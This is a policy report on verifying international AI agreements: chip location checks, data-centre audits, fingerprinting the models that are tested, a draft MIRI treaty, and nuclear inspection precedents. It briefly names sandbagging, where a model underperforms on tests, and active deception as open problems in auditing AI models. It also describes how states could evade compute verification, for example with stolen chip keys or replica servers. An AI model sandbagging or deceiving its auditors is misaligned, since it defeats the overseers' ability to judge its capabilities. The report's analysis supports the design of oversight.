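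A cheater can delay a chip's reply, which widens the area where the chip could be, but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen answer a distant landmark in 2 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre lines can carry replies faster than verifiers expect from ordinary internet routes, and that an adversary who takes over a landmark can fabricate the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* regards theft of the chip's key as the main security problem, since whoever has the key can answer from anywhere. The method also cannot detect chips in warehouses or in transit.

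It is cheap, however. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the low-level software on the chip) would cost under $1 million to develop, and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

Verifying a chip's location can also reveal little else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant device that would measure its distance from landmarks and then prove only that it was in a permitted area, without disclosing where. An ordinary delay test gives only a rough location, which supporters claim is accurate to within about 50 miles. That is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across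 the strait. The test also does not address remote access.

### Is location verification a backdoor?

A backdoor is hidden access that lets someone other than the owner read data on a machine or control it. Chinese regulators have raised fears of backdoors with Nvidia, and the company has campaigned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends an American bill to require location verification, argues that checking a chip's location by timing its reply requires none of these. The chip only has to sign a short message and return it. The software doesn't need to see the customer's data or what the chip is computing. It also doesn't need the ability to shut the chip down, so a chip found in a forbidden country would keep working.

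This correctly describes what the method requires, but a distrustful buyer still cannot verify what is in the chip. Customers usually cannot inspect chip firmware, and the manufacturer can replace it. If an update can add a location check, a later one could add something else. The buyer can monitor the network and confirm that the replies are short and infrequent, but this does not rule out a dormant function waiting for a signal. The key must also stay secret from the buyer, who could otherwise use it to fake the chip's location, so the buyer has to trust a component that it cannot be allowed to open.

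The legal assurance is also weaker than the bill's supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" them. Under that clause alone, a manufacturer could still include one. Buyers have some reason to suspect remote shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification, and four include kill switches.

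Better evidence for the buyer would have to come from the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests open-source designs for the security features, which outsiders could examine before manufacture. A buyer would then need to confirm that the finished chip matched the design, for example by scanning its physical layout. The paper lists that comparison among the unsolved research problems. A buyer who cannot accept the software could ask for site visits instead. The bill allows on-site audits, and its supporters recommend them for data centres with no outside network connection.

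### Inside the data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the operator first supply its export licence, an inventory, shipping logs and a plan of the racks. Inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers against the records.

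Auditors should also check that the machines run. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator might fake the live video with AI, so auditors would have to ask staff to do unexpected things on camera.

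An honest inspection shows only that the chips are there. To learn how they have been used, verifiers need the operator to list every job and the chip time it took. They then confirm a sample of the entries, perhaps by rerunning parts of the jobs on a secure machine, and calculate whether the unexplained time would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

A stricter limit on training runs makes inspection more intrusive, even if the inspectors use the same methods, because the operator must account for more of its computing. A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. If the limit on a training run is 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator could leave three quarters of the year's work unexplained and still show that it had not broken the limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of the year's work is enough to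 break it, so the operator would have to account for almost everything, including jobs for the army or for customers who had paid for secrecy.

Baker and colleagues studied how to check such accounts without giving away models, data or code. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on earlier literature and 18 interviews with experts, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They divide the task in two: showing that declared work follows the rules, and showing that there is no undeclared work. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

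- security features built into the chips, which would log what the chips do
- network taps that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, though their effectiveness is uncertain because staff may be loyal or good at lying. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. They also anticipate security objections that monitoring equipment could leak secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it, so they want both sides to vet the devices and several parties to approve any action the equipment could enforce.

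Engineers are trying to reduce how much equipment the two sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would capture the traffic for later checking. The design, which is still schematic, would involve monitoring one connection instead of thousands of chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a cruder option that reveals less. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. If inspectors physically limit the connections leaving each group of, say, 128 chips, the groups can still serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. The state can keep its secrets because inspectors need to see only the cables, not the code, but its machines can do less. This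 might suit a host state that mainly runs other people's models, but not one that wants to train its own.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the clearest estimate of when such checks might be ready. They assume the worst case: developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. On these assumptions, states cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

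### Testing the right model

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't assume that the model they test is the one the public or the army uses, because a developer can keep many versions. They learn nothing about the model in use unless it is the same as the one supplied for testing, and the developer will not want to hand over the weights to prove that it is.

The usual proposal begins with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights. If the developer changes a single weight, the code changes, but nobody can work back from the code to the weights. The developer loads the model onto a machine that runs only software both sides have approved. The machine calculates the fingerprint, runs the tests and releases the scores without showing the testers the weights.

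Next the verifier has to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The chips that serve customers could report the fingerprint of the model they are running, if the verifier trusts those chips. Alternatively, the verifier could collect some of the deployed system's answers and check that the tested model gives the same ones. This comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, and Baker and colleagues treat controlling this variation as a separate engineering problem.

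Even a perfect match does not rule out that the developer is running another model elsewhere. To do so, the verifier has to account for the developer's other chips. Checking an evaluation therefore requires most of the work of counting chips and auditing their use, as well as identifying the model.

The hardware itself is a source of suspicion. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature meant to shield data from whoever operates the machine, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A Chinese developer would also be trusting an American-designed chip with its model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can guard, and Harack and colleagues consider a jointly verified data centre on neutral ground, but either would take time to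 build.

Even if all this worked, the scores could still be sensitive. A government that has a model able to attack power grids may not want a rival to know how good it is. The machine could report only whether the model passed, but that would give the rival less information. The test might also measure the wrong thing. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability, among the open problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Miles Brundage and others on four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest, which is meant to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

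### What a draft treaty would require of third states

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine most of these methods in a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, and their terms are correspondingly strict.

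The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and get approval. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility. Each member has 120 days to find and register all such groups, with serial numbers and locations, and must then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of about 253,000, roughly 1/47 of the threshold in the American remote-access rule of November 2026.

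A third state would give up much control under these terms. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy, and each country would have a veto. A company in Brazil or India that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site, and either could refuse permission for the training run. Brazil and India would have no such power over training runs in the United States or China. Members would also need approval to move AI chips, even within their own borders. The treaty body could require equipment that let the Council switch chips off remotely, a function that defenders of location verification say their method does not need.

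In return, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Non-members would face a presumption of denial and possibly sanctions, and members might take stronger action against any country that seemed to be building superintelligence. For a country without its own chip industry, these terms would put a condition on supply, as would Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military ones, but concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

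Enforcing the cluster limit would also take inspectors deep into the domestic economy. Satellites cannot reliably detect clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times the limit. Scher and colleagues say that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They would rely on each government to search sales records, question technicians and use its police, while foreign inspectors watched. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit would have to drop by a factor of 81 in four years to remain equally strict. To avoid such reductions, they would restrict research on better algorithms and verify the restriction partly by interviewing researchers.

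### What feasibility leaves out

These studies can show that a method would work, or what it would take to make it work, but they are much weaker evidence about whether governments would accept it. Wasil and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both interviewed experts, who can judge whether a network tap is secure but cannot commit a defence ministry to installing one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and note that these may prevent monitoring before the technical limits do. Scher and colleagues say that the will to adopt their treaty does not exist.

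How much a method exposes also does not reliably predict how much a government will resist it. Avellar and Grunewald rate signal-delay tests as "not invasive" and site inspections as "invasive". Yet Singapore let American officials into a data centre in 2025, while Nvidia's critics in Beijing have treated the delay test as a possible backdoor, even though it reveals little more than a chip's rough location.

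## Historical cases: how states received nuclear and chemical weapons inspection

Most states accept nuclear inspection. Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported in September 2025 that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (Grossi 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). Under these agreements, the agency uses accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Of these states, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. The cases below are disputes, so they are good evidence of what states object to but not of how often they object.

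| Case | Who sought inspection | What the state feared | What it argued | What changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960–63 | United States and Britain | Espionage | Two or three visits a year are enough | Nothing. The final treaty needed no inspectors |
| India, from 1968 | Sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suppliers | China, and permanent lower rank | The treaty discriminates | A 2008 exemption that let it choose which sites to open |
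| Argentina and Brazil, to 1994 | The same | Each other, and dependence on suppliers | The same | Mutual inspection, civilian rule, economic opening |
| Brazil, 2004 | IAEA | Loss of its centrifuge design | Trade secrets | Inspectors settled for a partial view |
| United States, 1997–2009 | Treaty bodies it had helped to create | Loss of military and company secrets | Constitution and national security | Exemptions it wrote for itself |
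| Iraq, 1991–2003 | UN Security Council | A coup, Iran, American attack | Inspectors are spies | The threat of invasion |
| Iran, 2025–26 | IAEA and Western powers | Further attack | Inspection is impossible under attack | Nothing by November 2026, as far as the bombed sites are concerned |

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, neither side could impose inspection on the other, and the only consequence of refusing it was losing the treaty. Instruments abroad could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors.

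Moscow feared that inspections under a nuclear test ban would be used for espionage. In August 1960 it offered three inspections a year, against an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By the end of 1962 it was again offering two or three. American negotiators replied on 22 January 1963 that this was too few for all the parties to have confidence in the treaty, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. The next month they lowered their demand to seven, and the talks stalled. A misunderstanding made the deadlock worse. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already told the Soviet side that two to four would be enough. That April, the US State Department's *Telegram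 From the Department of State to the Embassy* instructed the ambassador to deny that Washington had meant to give that impression.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose instruments leave 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of reaching it and seven have a 14% chance. If five are secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one are 28% and 55%. Seven inspections are clearly better, but an expert cannot say whether 55% is enough, because that depends on how much harm a few undetected tests would do and how badly a government wants the treaty. The Kennedy administration disagreed internally over the number of inspections, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

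The espionage argument explains why Moscow wanted few inspections better than it explains why Moscow would accept no more than three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* pointed out in March 1963 that the Russians, despite their talk of spies, now seemed to think that three visits would not hurt them. Neither side changed its position on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and both went on testing underground.

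### India and the two classes of state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons and need not admit inspectors. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after it defeated India in a border war. The treaty therefore allowed India's main rival to keep its weapons, while India, if it joined, would have to renounce them and accept safeguards.

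India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats argued that the treaty discriminated between states, set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm, and would hold back civilian technology in poorer countries. India had also asked the nuclear powers for protection against a Chinese attack, but got no guarantee it thought reliable. The complaint about discrimination was sincere, since the treaty did treat states unequally, but it also let India keep the option of building a bomb.

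India objected to opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection while other states opened none of theirs. It did not object to inspection itself, and had accepted safeguards on the American-built reactors at Tarapur as a condition of their supply.

In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their export rules and later made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of major sales. India stayed outside this system for more than three decades and built its own reactors, but by the mid-2000s it was short of uranium to run them. By then the United States wanted India as a partner against China. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the safeguards condition, and in return India put 14 of its 22 reactors under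 safeguards. India chose which 14, kept the rest for military or other uninspected work, and has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Exclusion from trade brought India to bargain, but slowly, and the suppliers gave up more than India did. They might have held out longer if India had been less useful to them.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil also rejected the treaty as discriminatory, and for years they declined to bring fully into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. When the United States made safeguards on all nuclear activities a condition of its exports in 1978, both took this as proof that they could not rely on foreign suppliers. Each built an enrichment plant in secret and worried about what the other was doing.

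The two presidents began to address that second fear before they settled anything with the outside world. In 1987 Argentina's president showed his Brazilian counterpart the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil returned the invitation the next year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a joint declaration in November 1990 created a common system of nuclear accounts and began mutual inspections. In July 1991 the two states agreed to set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. In December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which extended safeguards to all the two states' nuclear material.

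ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes that the IAEA is also responsible for applying full safeguards in both countries and would refer any breach to the UN Security Council. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes joint inspections by the two agencies. So the governments ended up with much the same international inspection they had refused, plus a second body they controlled.

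According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), Brazil and Argentina gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions but insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion, which Brazil wanted for submarines, and they secured amendments to the Treaty of Tlatelolco before it took effect for them.

The system has lasted. ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections by April 2025, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025). It started slowly. Redick (2017) reports that the agency opened in July 1992 and that its inspectors had reached slightly fewer than half of about sixty facilities by mid-September 1993.

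The reasons the two governments changed their minds are less clear. Civilian presidents had replaced the generals in both countries by 1985. *Revisiting NPT Membership* (2019), an article in a Brazilian naval journal, stresses the economic crisis of the 1980s and the market reforms that followed, which changed domestic politics and made good relations with neighbours and creditors more valuable. These changes overlapped, so the case does not show that a joint agency would have been enough without them. It does suggest that the two rivals reassured each other before they admitted international inspectors.

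### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil accepted inspection, but with limits. In 2004 the IAEA needed to inspect a new enrichment plant at Resende before it started up. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes, and would not let inspectors see behind them. It said the design was its own and commercially valuable. Some American analysts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide how much of the design had come from abroad.

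After several months the agency agreed to inspect the plant without seeing the machines in full. Inspectors could see the pipes and connections around them and measure the uranium entering and leaving.

They could accept this because an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium. If F kilograms of feed go in, and P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste come out, then

F = P + W and Fx_F = Px_P + Wx_W

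where each x is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.711%. If the waste contains 0.3%, a plant needs 9 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of reactor fuel at 4%. It needs about 48 kilograms of feed for each kilogram at 20%. An operator who claims to be making reactor fuel but is enriching further will have too little product for the feed used, and a sample from the pipe will show the wrong composition. The inspectors did need to see the piping, though, because a hidden pipe could carry uranium past their instruments.

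Brazil has not compromised on the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Nuclear Engineering International reported that neither Brazil nor Argentina intended to join the protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to treat the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol in its export rules, which removed much of the commercial pressure on both countries to sign. Brazil's argument about equality and its interest in protecting Resende are both reasons to refuse the protocol, and it is hard to tell how much each matters.

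### The United States as the inspected party

The United States promoted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all members equally and opens private chemical plants as well as military sites to inspection. A member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it may shield sensitive items from view.

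When the US Senate considered ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, opponents feared that foreign inspectors would carry off trade secrets and see defence work unrelated to chemical weapons. They also argued that searching private property without a warrant would breach the Constitution. Congress addressed these objections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act requires the government to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry, bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, and lets the president deny any inspection request that he decides may threaten national security.

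The warrant rule fits the convention reasonably well, since the convention's text makes some allowance for constitutional limits on searches. The presidential power does not, because it lets the inspected state decide whether an inspection happens. No president is known to have used it, but Congress wrote it for challenge inspections, and no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Critics warned when Congress wrote it that other governments would claim the same right.

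The American Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, contains a similar exclusion. The United States accepts the standard text except where inspection would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places or information connected with them. The US government alone decides which activities those are. The legal objection to this exclusion is weaker than for chemical weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspection.

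The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States to accept inspections, but it opened its civilian nuclear plants to them because allies had complained. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others protested that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and might leak their designs, while American competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to put all American nuclear activities without direct national security significance under the same safeguards. The IAEA has only ever inspected a few of the plants on the American list, since it gains little from checking whether a country with thousands of warheads is diverting uranium. The offer still answered part of the complaint, and West Germany and Japan ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s. They accepted largely symbolic reciprocity, which suggests that their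 complaint was partly about status.

### Iraq and the inspectors who spied

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council required it to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country, and decided that sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. Iraq had no say in the terms and had to accept them as a condition of the ceasefire.

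Iraq hid documents, delayed UNSCOM's inspectors and shut them out of presidential sites. It accused the inspectors of spying for Washington, a charge that was convenient for Iraq but partly true. UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments, relied on American surveillance flights, and intercepted Iraqi communications to find out how officials were hiding evidence. Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post in March 1999 that American intelligence services had also used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. The inspectors had left in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

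Iraq concealed weapons programmes from the beginning, years before the eavesdropping that Gellman described, so the spying does not prove that Iraq would have cooperated with honest inspectors. UNSCOM also destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons despite the obstruction. But the commission lost its remaining credibility because of the disclosures, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

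Even after that reform, Iraq kept the new inspectors out until late 2002, when it admitted them as American forces were preparing to invade. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Hussein told his American interrogators that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response. By 2002, then, he had little to hide except the lack of weapons, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why a compliant state may keep inspectors out.

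### Iran under attack

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of the agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and, by the end of June, had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

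Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister tried to restore cooperation with an agreement in Cairo that September. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reported that it set out procedures for inspecting all Iranian facilities and for reporting on the bombed ones, including the nuclear material there. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, warned that Iran would stop implementing the agreement if anyone attacked the country again or restored old UN resolutions, according to Iran Front Page's *Iran warns IAEA*. UN sanctions returned later that month. On 20 November the board demanded full compliance, with only 19 of its 35 members in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

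On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council, so the Arms Control Association expects no action there (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). As of November, the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

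Najafi made Iran's legal case on the day of the September vote, in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). He said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and that the agency had admitted as much by withdrawing its own staff. He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can sometimes excuse a state from an obligation that it can no longer perform or whose basis has fundamentally changed. He insisted that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to carry them out, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

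Iran also argues that inspection helps its attackers. *Iran Rejects IAEA Calls to Resume Nuclear Inspections*, from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet sympathetic to Tehran, reports that Iran accused the agency of exposing confidential details about the nature and location of its uranium. In November, Najafi asked whether inspectors' findings could guide new strikes and said Iran would judge each request separately, according to the same outlet's *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. Grossi "vigorously" rejects the charge that his agency aided the attacks and says nobody can believe that one of its reports would trigger military action, according to The National (2025). His reply addresses the claim that the board's finding gave Israel a pretext but not the worry that inspections could help attackers choose targets, although Najafi's September statement contains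 no evidence that inspection data guided a strike.

Grossi takes the opposite legal view. He told the IAEA board in 2025 that an Iranian statute may bind Iranians but cannot create obligations for the agency, and that the safeguards agreement remains in force. In October 2026, according to Arab News, he told the Security Council that it is a basic principle of international law that no state may unilaterally suspend such obligations under any circumstances. He accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and has offered to adapt procedures to Iran's security concerns as long as they stay within the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice but does not provide for a suspension, so Iran has to rely on general treaty law to justify one.

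The pattern of access suggests that physical danger is only part of Iran's reason for restricting inspections. The agency lists 22 declared facilities, of which 13 escaped damage in June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran occasionally let inspectors into undamaged sites afterwards, but never into the bombed ones. The agency stopped all inspections when the attacks resumed in February 2026. By early June it had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, even though Iran had reported four attacks there in March and April. Inspectors at a power reactor learn little that an attacker could use, whereas inspectors at the tunnels near Isfahan might learn where Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium, of which it had 440.9 kilograms before the war.

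Iran can also trade access for concessions. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. A government would keep inspectors away from Isfahan whether it was protecting its uranium from bombs, saving access for a bargain or secretly building a weapon, so Iran's reason cannot be inferred from the refusal alone.

### How far the nuclear analogy reaches chips

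Nuclear inspectors look for uranium-235 and plutonium, which are rare, have few uses, and emit characteristic radiation that makes them easy to recognise. The quantities that matter are also known. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly what a first bomb would need, a figure that has barely changed in decades. Iran's missing stock, enriched to 60%, contains about ten times that amount. An AI chip, by contrast, has no signature that shows whether it is running a military or a commercial job, and the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve.

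The method that settled the Resende dispute would not work as well for AI. Inspectors of a data centre can add up chip time, as they add up uranium, and ask the operator to account for all of it, but they cannot sample the output to learn what the chips were used for. A finished model is a file that the operator can copy or delete, and its size does not show how much computation produced it. An operator that covers its machines, as Brazil did, has to prove in some other way what they were doing, and engineers are still developing ways to do this.

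The number of sites and who owns them are a further difficulty. Brazil and Argentina together have 77 nuclear facilities, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the Future* (2022), and their joint inspectorate, ABACC, had inspected fewer than thirty in its first fourteen months. A chip regime with a low threshold would cover far more sites, most of them private and serving customers with secrets of their own. Chemical inspection is the better precedent here because it covers ordinary companies, including American ones since 2000. It required a body of law on warrants, samples and confidentiality, and governments would probably need similar laws for data centres.

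Chips have a much shorter useful life than enriched uranium, which affects inspection in two opposite ways. Enriched uranium stays dangerous for longer than any government will last, so the IAEA's year and a half without access to Iran's stock will not matter less with time. Missing chips will be outdated within several years, so the harm from losing track of them shrinks. But inspectors can never finish their inventory, because operators keep replacing the machines.

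The political lessons depend less on the technology. How many inspections are enough will be a political choice for training runs, as it was for tremors. Governments that write inspection rules will probably exempt their own security work, as Washington did twice, and the states asked to accept those rules will notice. Because the American military uses commercial data centres, such an exemption would be wider than it was for chemical plants. Johnson's offer shows that a supplier can reduce the resentment with a small concession, by opening some of its own sites, at least to friendly states.

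The lesson of Iraq and Iran applies only partly to AI. Large data centres are already visible from above, so an attacker would learn little about their location from inspections. But inspectors could reveal which halls do military work and which cables or cooling plants they depend on, and a state that expects to be bombed would want to keep that secret. Employing inspectors directly, as the UN did after UNSCOM, removes one route for espionage but does not stop a member government from reading the reports.

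ABACC is an attractive model because it turned an outside demand into an agreement between neighbours. It worked for Brazil and Argentina, which had similar nuclear programmes, no bombs and no recent war with each other. The United States and China lack the first two advantages in AI, because their chip industries are very different and both already use AI for military purposes. Two host states, such as Singapore and Malaysia, would fit the model better, but the United States is the party that wants reassurance about their data centres, and it would have to accept the joint body's findings, much as the IAEA works with ABACC's.

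India's long refusal may be the hardest of these cases to repeat. A reactor runs for forty years or more, so India could wait decades for suppliers to change their terms. A state cut off from new chips falls behind within a few years unless it can make its own. A chip supplier therefore has more leverage than uranium suppliers had, as long as no rival appears.

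## Observed responses: countries that host American AI chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use access to American chips as leverage over almost every country at once. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, each with a different limit on American chips, and allowed larger supplies for operators that accepted American monitoring.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, were in the top tier and faced no national limit. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, where BIS would refuse nearly all applications. The middle tier was every other country, including Singapore, Malaysia, the Emirates, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members.

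Between 2025 and 2027, each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million under ordinary licences. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

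Companies that wanted to build large data centres in the middle tier could apply for authorisation in advance. Once authorised, a top-tier company could supply its own sites without separate licences, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep half of its computing power in the United States. A Japanese company with a million chips could therefore install up to 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 in the middle tier as a whole. A middle-tier company could get an authorisation for a single country, covering up to about 320,000 chips over two years. Authorised companies had to meet American security standards, report to BIS and let American officials review their sites.

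The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some EU states and called the Union an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised the treatment of his country, a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops but which the rule ranked below neutral Ireland. Swiss officials also raised their country's ranking with Washington. Like India in 1968, these governments objected mainly to being ranked below their neighbours, and much less to the inspections.

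In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The allies' complaints may not have been decisive, since a new president had taken office and American chip and cloud companies had lobbied hard. The announcement came two days before companies had to comply, so nobody learned which second-tier governments would have accepted the conditions to get more chips.

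### Bargains in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates had already begun to negotiate its own terms. Its leading AI company, the state-backed G42, once had close ties to Chinese suppliers. Over about two years, G42 gained increasing access to American chips in stages, each with new conditions.

| Date | What the Emirates gained | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A $1.5 billion investment in G42 by Microsoft | A binding assurance agreement on security, and removal of Chinese equipment |
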